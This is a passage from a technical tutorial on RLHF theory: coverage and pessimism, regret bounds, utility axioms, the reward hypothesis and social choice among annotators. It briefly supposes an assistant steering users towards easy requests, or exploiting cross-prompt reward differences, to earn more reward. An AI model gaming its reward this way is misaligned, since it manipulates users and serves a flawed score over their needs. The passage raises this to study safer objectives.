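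The loss is therefore no larger than the width of the best response's interval. If we instead pick the response with the highest estimate, the same argument gives a bound that also includes the chosen response's uncertainty, which may be enormous. So pessimism requires good data about the best response, while picking the highest estimate requires good data about every response that might have the highest estimate.

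### Maximum likelihood, pessimism and coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is linear. Each response has d known features, such as the numbers that a language model passes to its last layer, and the reward is their sum weighted by an unknown vector θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

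‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

when the comparisons cover every direction that matters; otherwise the bound needs a small extra term. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. C is a constant, and γ is the value of p(1 − p) for a pair whose scores differ by a preset limit. With a limit of 5, 1/γ² is about 22,600, so the formula is better for seeing how the error shrinks with n than for setting a labelling budget.

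Maximum likelihood therefore achieves a low average error on pairs like those in the data. But Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four responses in which picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every n above 1. More data won't necessarily help if the extra comparisons are between other responses. In the example above, a million more comparisons of A with B would not improve the estimate for C.

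Their pessimistic method starts with all the weight vectors that satisfy the error bound. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward over that set, then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. In the four-response problem, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general the loss is at most the error bound above, up to a constant, times a coverage term:

‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖

Here φ* is the average feature vector of the best responses, Σ summarises the feature differences between the responses that labellers compared, and v is any fixed reference vector. With B as the reference, the coverage term for a response that has m of the n comparisons is √(n/m). This is 1.00 for A and 15.8 for C. If A is the best response, the guarantee is about as good as if all the data had been about A. If C is the best, the guarantee is 16 times looser and the pessimistic policy will probably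 miss it. This is a drawback of pessimism, and a team can reduce it only by collecting more comparisons of C.

The reference vector is necessary because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. Without it, the coverage term could be infinite even for a response that labellers had compared thousands of times.

Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor across all such problems. They also showed that, with large samples, fitting the ranking model directly uses the data more efficiently than splitting rankings into pairs.

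The pessimistic method can't be applied directly to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty for leaving the reference policy as a practical substitute, but it is a rough one because it depends on how much more likely a response has become, not on how many times labellers compared it. If the reference policy produces A and C equally often, the penalty treats them identically.

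### When low error guarantees low regret

The linear model limits how wrong a reward model can be about unfamiliar responses. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) drops this restriction and considers any reward function whose average error on the data distribution is at most ε. The paper shows that a small ε does not guarantee low regret for a policy that is optimal for such a function.

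If the data distribution gives every state and action some positive probability, a small enough average error guarantees regret below any chosen level. For a single prompt, let ε be the average error and m the smallest probability that the data distribution gives to any response. The regret is at most the error on the best response plus the error on the chosen one. Each has a weight of at least m in the average, so the regret is at most ε/m. With m = 0.1, an average error of 0.01 limits regret to 0.1. But there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so some response must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, and no achievable error is small enough for this bound to be useful.

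Fluri and colleagues found that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret. Suppose a harmful response makes up 0.1% of the data, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but scores everything else correctly. The average error is only 0.01, yet a policy that maximises the score may produce the harmful response every time.

Collecting the data more cleverly may not solve this. Suppose an environment has 1,000 bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of them accounts for no more than 0.1 per cent. A reward model could be badly wrong about that policy with almost no increase in its average error. In language, there are far more than 1,000 ways to give a bad answer.

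The problem can persist with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy produces a bad response one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 13.8 points but scores all other responses equally. With β = 1, exponential tilting multiplies the bad response's odds by e^13.8, or about a million, so the trained policy produces it half the time. The reward model's average error under the reference policy is 0.000014, and the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only 6.2 nats.

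Two changes would rule out this example. One is to limit the *largest* error, since regret is at most twice the largest error on any response. The other is to limit the range of scores, provided the penalty is strong enough. If scores must lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, tilting can raise a response's odds by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.05 the maximum factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit.

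A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually produces. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model sometimes trained a better policy because its scores were more spread out. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

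### Regret when the penalty counts

Much recent theory measures regret on the KL-regularised objective J, so the penalty counts towards regret along with the reward. The regret of a policy π is then exactly β KL(π‖π*), by the previous section's formula for the shortfall. This regret falls faster than the loss in reward as the amount of data grows.

Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy produces each half the time, and β = 1. If the reward model's score gap is wrong by 0.1, the trained policy produces one of them 52.5 per cent of the time and its regret is 0.00125. Halving the error to 0.05 cuts the regret to about a quarter, because KL divergence is approximately quadratic near its minimum. Estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

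The fast rate requires a strong enough penalty. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out where it stops for a table of S prompts and A possible responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. Coverage enters through K, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. In the previous section's three-response example, K is 2.6 at β = 1 and 4.0 at β = 0.5, so weakening the penalty requires better coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on regret are:

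- SAK/(βn) if β is at least √(SAK/n)
- √(SAK/n) if β is smaller

With 100 prompts, 10 responses each, K = 5 and 500,000 observations, the bound changes form at β = 0.1. It is 0.02 at β = 0.5 and 0.1 for any β below 0.1. Ji and colleagues also proved lower bounds that match these up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm could do much better in the worst case.

Their pessimistic algorithm subtracts √(4 log(2SA/δ)/N) from the average reward of a response seen N times, then applies exponential tilting to the result. For 1,000 prompt–response pairs (SA = 1,000) and δ = 0.05, the deduction is 0.21 after 1,000 observations and 3.26 after four. Since rewards range from 0 to 1, a high average barely helps a response seen only four times.

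Zhao and colleagues studied reward functions that generalise across prompts. They proved that, to reach the fast rate, the data must cover the responses that the optimal policy would produce but need not cover others. Other f-divergences can reach the fast rate without coverage or pessimism if the second derivative of f never falls below some positive number. KL doesn't meet this condition because the second derivative of x log x is 1/x, which approaches zero for responses that the policy has made much more likely. The mixed chi-squared divergence from the previous section does, since its second derivative is 1/x + 2.

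These guarantees apply to the regularised objective, which penalises a policy for moving away from the reference policy. If the reference policy is mediocre, a policy can have almost no regret and still get much less reward than the best available response would, because the penalty keeps it close to the reference.

### Can a team use the estimates as they are?

Most RLHF code doesn't subtract a penalty for uncertainty from its reward estimates. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this "greedy" approach also reaches the 1/n rate. If scores lie between 0 and 1, exponential tilting can't change any response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). Data from the reference policy therefore provide at least some coverage of every policy that could be optimal.

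This is consistent with the failure that Zhu and colleagues found, because their policy always picks the highest estimate. Suppose a reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and the estimated scores are again 0.62, 0 and 1.10. With β = 1, the greedy policy produces C 51 per cent of the time and A 32 per cent. With β = 0.1, it produces C 99 per cent of the time, so the protection is lost.

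The sample requirement shows the same thing. For comparisons drawn from the reference policy and a list of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one, Wu and colleagues need

n ≥ (6/β) exp(2/β + 1) log(N/δ)/ε

to bring the regret down to ε. With N = 1,000 and both δ and ε at 0.05, this is about 24,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 16 trillion at β = 0.1. These are sufficient numbers, and real problems may need far fewer. The team's simulations, which used six actions and β = 1, found that greedy sampling did only slightly worse than methods that allow for uncertainty.

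The simulations covered online learning, in which the policy keeps collecting new comparisons as it improves. Wu and colleagues proved that total regret over T rounds in this setting grows only like log T. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* extended the logarithmic rate to other divergences by adding a bonus for uncertain responses so that the policy will try them. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it makes sense online because new labels can correct a score that is too high.

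In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) judges the fitted reward model only by whether it ranks the right response first. By that criterion, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality shows why this is plausible. If A beats B 65 per cent of the time, the chance that B wins the majority of n comparisons is at most exp(−0.045n), or about 1 per cent for n = 100.

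Kang's theorem assumes that the best response leads every alternative by at least a fixed margin, for every prompt and every reward function the learner might fit. If A's win rate were 51 per cent, the same inequality would guarantee a chance of a wrong majority of at most 5 per cent only after about 15,000 comparisons. A chatbot's best answer usually has paraphrases that are almost as good, so it is unlikely to lead all of them by a useful margin. Picking a near-equal paraphrase does little harm, but the exponential rate depends on excluding such cases. In Kang's offline simulation, an exponential curve fitted the decline in loss better than a 1/n curve, but Kang had searched for a problem with a clear margin and says the simulation does not satisfy all the theorem's conditions.

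### When no candidate is correct

Most of these results assume realizability, meaning the true reward is one of the functions the model can represent. If response quality peaks at a moderate length but the reward model is linear in length, even the best fit is wrong, and more data won't fix it.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure misspecification with a number ζ, the largest error that the best available function makes on any prompt and response. Their regret bounds contain extra terms that depend on ζ, and reduce to the standard bounds when ζ is zero. The algorithm needs ζ as an input in advance to set its allowance for uncertainty, but for a language model nobody can measure the largest error over all possible responses.

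The labels may also be wrong. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes that labels come from several sources whose total deviation from the true preferences stays within a budget, and proves upper and lower bounds on regret that grow in the same way with this budget. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a mix of true acceptability and a spurious feature that labellers favoured, and gives an example with two responses in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate.

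### What a team can check

| Assumption | Available check |
|---|---|
| Comparisons are independent | Keep all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the train–test split, and count rankings instead of pairs |
| Nobody chose the model using the test data | Keep a final test set that plays no part in selection |
| Learned scores have a limited range | Clip them |
| The data cover the optimal policy | Measure coverage for the trained policy, since the optimal one is unknown |
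| The model can represent the true reward | Look for poor calibration and for cycles, which can refute the assumption but not confirm it |
| The best response has a clear margin | Compare a few leading responses many times |
| The largest possible error is known | None |

Coverage deserves the most effort. Zhao and colleagues note that for a small table of prompts and responses, a team can measure coverage by counting how often each pair appears. For a linear reward, a team can compute φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where φ is a response's feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. A large value means that the data contain little information about that response's combination of features. For neural networks, a team can only approximate coverage, and applying the linear formula to the last layer's features assumes that those features capture every relevant difference.

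A team can test the reward model more directly by sampling pairs of responses from the trained policy, having people compare them, and measuring how often the reward model agrees. If the pairs are independent, 738 of them are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability, without assuming realizability or the Bradley–Terry model. The estimate applies only to the policy that produced the responses, so the team needs new comparisons after further training. Accuracy on a public benchmark is a poor substitute because, as Razin and colleagues point out, the benchmark's responses may differ substantially from the policy's.

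## Utility theory: when one number can represent what a person wants

The guarantees in the last section assume that a true reward exists and describe how well data can estimate it. Utility theory explains when a single number can represent a person's preferences and what that number means. A student needs one theorem, whose proof fits on a page, and a handful of counterexamples. They can learn the versions of the theorem that also derive a person's probabilities later.

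### Ranking, measuring and averaging

Suppose a person prefers answer A to B and B to C. The scores 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Such scores are called an ordinal utility. For a finite set of options, they exist whenever the person can compare every pair and the comparisons are consistent with one another.

A cardinal utility represents how far apart options are as well as their order, so it lets us say that A improves on B twice as much as B improves on C, which we can't conclude from a ranking alone. Dyer and Sarin therefore treat strength of preference as a separate notion and represent it with a "measurable value function."

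A further claim is that the person ranks gambles by their average utility. RLHF relies on this claim because a policy is a gamble over responses and the training objective averages their scores. A person could have definite feelings about how much better A is than B and still turn down a gamble with higher average utility than the alternative.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person ranks gambles by expected utility if and only if their preferences satisfy four axioms:

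- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: X is at least as good as Y exactly when a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, is at least as good as the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

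The proof constructs the utility from the person's own choices. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst.

1. By continuity, each outcome x has a probability u(x) that makes the person indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability u(x) and otherwise C. So u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.
2. By independence, replacing an outcome inside a larger gamble with an equally good gamble leaves the person indifferent. Replace every outcome with its gamble from step 1.
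3. Only A and C are now left. The total probability of A is Σ p(x)u(x), which is the expected utility of the original gamble.
4. Independence also implies that a higher chance of A is better, so the person ranks gambles by expected utility.

If u(B) = 0.70, for example, an even chance of A or B is as good as an 85 per cent chance of A.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but once it is made, the person's preferences determine the other utilities. Suppose the expectation of another function, v, ranks the gambles in the same way. Since B is as good as a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, v(B) must equal 0.7v(A) + 0.3v(C). The same reasoning applies to every other outcome, so v = a + bu for some constants a and b, with b positive. Utility is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, the kind that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Squaring u keeps the order of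 A, B and C but moves B to 0.49, which wrongly predicts that the person would give up B for a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C.

### Two numbers for the same answer

Utilities and Bradley–Terry scores are different quantities, though students easily confuse them because both have an arbitrary zero. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. On a scale from C = 0 to A = 1, B's utility is 0.70. Suppose the same person also picks B over C 90 per cent of the time and A over B 60 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry score gaps are then log 9 = 2.20 between B and C and log 1.5 = 0.41 between A and B, which put B at 2.20/2.60 = 0.84 on the same scale.

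Both numbers are calculated correctly. The 0.84 depends on how consistently the person chooses, and people choose consistently when a difference is easy to see. The 0.70 depends on how much risk of C they would accept for a chance of A. The two would match if people made every choice by comparing von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with equally large noise each time, but choices between guaranteed outcomes can't test that assumption about people.

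Both scales rank a policy that always produces A first, so the difference between them matters only when no such policy is available. Suppose one policy produces A 80 per cent of the time and C otherwise, while another always produces B. The person prefers the first, since 0.80 exceeds 0.70. Training on the Bradley–Terry scores favours the second, since 0.80 is less than 0.84. The two scales rank these policies differently whenever the first policy's chance of producing A is between 70 and 84 per cent.

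Strength of preference may give yet another number. Someone might feel that B is halfway between C and A, but dislike risk enough to demand a 70 per cent chance of A before giving up B for a gamble between A and C. *Relative Risk Aversion* points out that choices between gambles reflect both strength of preference and attitude to risk, and that conventional measures of risk attitude do not separate the two. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives extra conditions under which a utility for gambles also measures strength of preference. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing the new utility for gambles with the older, riskless kind.

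In language-model training, the problem appears mostly as a trade-off between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of correcting an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Labellers would choose either improvement nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm given only which response won on each prompt can always select the model its developer would most prefer. Training still makes such trade-offs. In one DPO run, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the validation prompts they tracked ended higher than it began.

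Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay for the better response. Five labellers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and reported taking roughly 6–10 per cent longer than for ordinary comparisons. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56 per cent lower squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the first model was trained on the same kind of label used in the test. The amounts were also hypothetical, and treating them as utilities assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller, which is false for anyone risk-averse about money.

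The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem suggests an alternative, which is to ask people to choose between gambles. Each answer is still ordinal, but enough of them determine a cardinal scale. For example, a team could ask whether a labeller would rather have the spelling correction for certain or a 1 per cent chance of the medical one.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning also requires utility to be a sum of rewards collected step by step. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected value of such a sum. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what this requires. They define a goal as a preference between gambles over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

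The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee that a reward can represent a person's preferences, if the reward may depend on the whole history. The designer can set each step's reward equal to the change in utility at that step, so the rewards add up to the utility of the full history. But computing such a reward may require perfect memory of the history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, requires a fifth axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

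Take any two histories and add the same step t to the beginning of both. The axiom requires the difference in their utilities to shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that is the same for every pair of histories. If one history is better by 10 and γ(t) = 0.9, it must still be better by 9 after the addition. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five axioms hold if and only if the utility has the form

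u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the recursion behind the Bellman equation, with a discount that can vary from step to step. The reward r is unique up to a positive factor. Its zero is no longer arbitrary, because the empty history has a utility of zero.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes keeping a promise as one of the goals that are hard to express with a Markov reward. It is hard because the goal can violate the fifth axiom. Meeting Ann is better than meeting Bob after a promise to meet Ann, but worse after a promise to meet Bob. Multiplying a difference by a factor of zero or more can't reverse its sign, so the axiom fails unless the observation includes a record of the promise.

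*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) gives a smaller example that makes a good exercise. An agent has two actions and must take a different one in each of two states. The acceptable policies are therefore (1, 2) and (2, 1), where the numbers are the actions taken in the first and second states, and the unacceptable ones are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the agent visits each state once whatever it does. Each pair of policies uses each action once in each state, so the two pairs have the same total reward. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

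This task breaks the fifth axiom, and the agent can perform it if the state records the earlier action. Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples depends on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues' assumptions exclude that case because the policies in question produce identical histories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three broader classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does.

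Abel and colleagues' algorithm uses linear programming to find a reward that makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal in a finite environment, or to show that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no such reward. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

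Adding memory to the state lets utility depend on more of the history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if this dependence is unrestricted, a function that gives 1 to exactly the observed sequence of actions and 0 to everything else explains any behaviour. A designer should therefore add only the memory the task needs. Restricting utility to what the state records hardly matters for a single chatbot response, because the state already contains the prompt and all text so far. It matters more for robots with limited sensors and agents that discard old context.

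### Must preferences be complete?

Completeness allows someone to be indifferent but not to lack a preference altogether. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone exactly indifferent between the two would choose whichever came with an extra $100, while someone who lacked a preference altogether might still be unable to decide. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that involve incomplete preferences.

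A comparison form that requires an answer hides cases where the labeller has no preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data can't reveal a person's values in hard choices, because there is no preference to record. Repeated comparisons could still hint that a choice is hard. Suppose labellers split evenly between A and B, and also between B and a slightly improved A, yet almost always choose the improved A over the original. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results.

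Defenders of completeness reply with a money pump, an argument that someone with certain preferences can be exploited. Someone who has the improved A and no preference between it and B might swap it for B, then swap B for the original A, ending up with something worse than they started with. Johan Gustafsson developed this argument in 2022 and used completeness to derive the other axioms. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, citing work by Elliott Thornley and Steve Petersen, an agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent has to remember what it gave up, but its preferences can stay incomplete.

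The money pump therefore doesn't show that rationality requires completeness. A better reason for engineers to assume completeness is that a policy has to produce some response, and a single score determines which one. A team that doesn't want labellers' forced choices to settle hard cases can train separate scores for, say, helpfulness and safety, and decide openly how to weigh them.

Incomplete preferences may make a system safer. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 for an easy request and 0.6 for a hard one. If it maximises its total reward over many requests, it has a reason to steer users towards easy ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an agent should rank courses of action only when they involve the same sequence of requests, although they say it is unclear how to build this at scale. In ordinary preference data, labellers already compare only responses to the same prompt.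 But a reward model scores responses to all prompts on one scale, so an agent that can influence its next prompt could exploit differences between prompts that no labeller judged.

### Allais and independence

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to independence in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
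|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| 2A | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A. The first choice implies that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u(0), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices.

The best reply also comes from the table. Within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever option the person picks, so only the last 11 tickets matter. The two choices are identical there, so people who learned that their ticket was one of those 11 would have no reason to treat the choices differently. Critics answer that winning nothing is worse when the person could have taken a guaranteed million dollars. A defender of the theory can count that disappointment as part of the outcome, but if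 any feeling can count, almost no pattern of choice would violate the theory.

A reward-learning researcher doesn't have to settle this dispute, because modelling people and choosing an objective are separate tasks. A model of how labellers choose between gambles should allow for Allais's pattern if labellers show it. Bowling and colleagues argue that such behaviour doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because people's goals differ from the choices they make in pursuing them.

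A designer may also have a good reason to violate independence. Suppose a team wants the most helpful policy whose average harm is at most 0.5. Policy X has a helpfulness of 1 and no harm, and policy Y has a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 1. The team must choose X, because Y breaks the limit. Now suppose half of all requests go to a fixed system with no helpfulness and no harm. Using Y for the rest gives an average helpfulness of 1 and an average harm of 0.5, which is within the limit, while using X gives an average helpfulness of 0.5. The team now prefers Y, although the added system is the same in both cases. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can break both independence and continuity. A student who wants to work on safety limits should also learn constrained optimisation.

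### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to using preferences as the target at all. People construct preferences from reasons and values, but a preference records only which option is better, not why. Suppose two labellers choose the same short medical answer, one because it is clear and the other because it leaves out an unproven treatment. Their labels are identical, but they would disagree about a long answer that mentions only proven treatments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat preferences and the values behind them as fixed and the same for everyone.

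*AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that the norms of a role can also conflict in incommensurable ways, so changing the target doesn't remove hard choices. It also predicts that preference data will remain important because behavioural data are abundant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function can work within a narrow context, where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

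The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT followed written instructions, so their choices were partly judgements about whether a response met a standard. A team could also ask which response better follows the norms for a medical assistant and fit the same choice model to the answers. The objection therefore gives little reason to drop the mathematics in this section, but it is a good reason to word the labelling question carefully, record labellers' reasons, and be cautious about using a reward model outside the role it was trained for.

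### When richer features expose inconsistency

One person's preferences may satisfy every axiom while the pooled choices of many people do not, because majorities can form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this interacts with a reward model's embedding, the list of features from which it computes a score. They measure how much worse the reward model predicts choices than a model that knows the true pooled win rates, and split this excess loss exactly into two parts:

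- Embedding loss comes from responses that the embedding can't tell apart.
- Agreement cost comes from the failure of any single score to fit the win rates that remain visible.

In their example, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. If the embedding can't distinguish the first response from the third, every pair is evenly matched once the win rates are averaged over responses that look alike. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, so the whole loss, 0.057 nats for each pair of different responses, is embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three, the embedding loss is zero. Matching the win rates would then require score gaps that add up to 3 log 2 = 2.08 around the cycle, but the gaps between actual scores always add up to zero. Equal scores are still the best fit, and the same 0.057 nats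 is now agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on the excess loss, with one part for embedding loss and another for cycles. As the embedding becomes richer, the part for embedding loss never rises and the part for cycles never falls. They found the same pattern for both reward models and DPO in experiments on artificial data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The total loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

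However, if a richer embedding keeps all the old distinctions, a reward model that can assign any score to each embedding can ignore the new features and reproduce its old scores. Its lowest possible loss therefore can't rise, as the example illustrates. The increases in the experiments probably come from limits on the scores or imperfect fitting.

The split still helps a team decide what to do about a poor fit. A larger model can reduce embedding loss, but if most of the loss is agreement cost, extra features won't help and the team needs something other than one pooled score. Measuring the two parts takes repeated judgements of the same pairs.

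## Social choice: what happens when annotators disagree

Fitting one score to annotators who disagree amounts to combining their votes. A student can use social choice theory to identify the voting rule and find alternatives. This requires two voting rules, the exact statements of two impossibility theorems (the proofs can wait), and one worked example in which a reward model contradicts every annotator.

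### Fitting one score is a vote

Suppose five annotators rank three answers to a prompt. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

Suppose three annotators rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that wins a majority vote against every rival. The Borda count instead gives an option one point for each rival it beats in each annotator's ranking. A gets 6 points, all from the first three annotators, and C gets 2, both from the other two. B gets 3 points from the first three and 4 from the other two, so it wins with 7.

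A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair also ranks B first. With C's score set to zero, B scores 1.55 and A scores 1.24. The model predicts that annotators prefer B to A 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of them do.

This follows from the fitting condition in the section on choice models, which requires each option's predicted number of wins to equal its actual number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition in a short proof. An option's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn opponent rises with its score, counting a tie when the option is drawn against itself, so options with more actual wins must get higher scores. An option's total number of wins across all annotators is its Borda count.

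Training the policy then enlarges the gap. If the reference policy produces the three answers equally often and β = 0.1, exponential tilting gives B a probability of about 95 per cent and A about 5 per cent.

Many teams clean their data before fitting by replacing the split votes on each pair with the majority's label, which can reverse this result. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now comes first.

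It isn't obvious which winner is better. Two of the five annotators rank A last, and none rank B last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, but critics object that it rewards bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the comparison set. Suppose the team adds three paraphrases of B, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of it. A now wins 15 votes over its five pairings, and each version of B wins 14.5, so A comes first. This matters for language models, which often produce many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives an answer less weight if there are similar answers in the set, so four versions of B count about as much as one. The team still has to decide how to measure the distance between answers.

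### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the link with the Borda count in a more general setting. It uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they were following. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a score for each option that can vary freely, and a penalty on squared scores. The fitted scores then rank options by their Borda count, averaged over the hidden context.

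The main example in "Distributional Preference Learning" is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can tell them about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the others gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer that omits it, so training on the reward model leads the chatbot to leave it out.

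A fitted Bradley–Terry model can rank options incorrectly even when a majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. Suppose that A, B and C are worth 10, 1 and 0 to three annotators, and 0, 1 and 0.5 to two others. The average utilities are 6, 1 and 0.2. A majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, but the model still ranks B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option. In general, though, no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always recover that order.

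### Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite

Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A, and a third ranks C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it leaves no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option head to head.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, and the rule meets four conditions:

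- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every combination of complete, transitive individual rankings.
- Collective rationality: the collective ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each individual orders X and Y.

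Then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that there is one voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows. (Luce's axiom has the same name as Arrow's independence condition, but it concerns the odds of choosing one option over another, not the combination of rankings.)

Bradley–Terry fitting avoids dictatorship by violating independence. Suppose the two annotators who rank B first change their rankings from B, C, A to B, A, C. Nobody has changed their preference between A and B, but A now has 8 Borda points to B's 7, so the collective order of A and B reverses.

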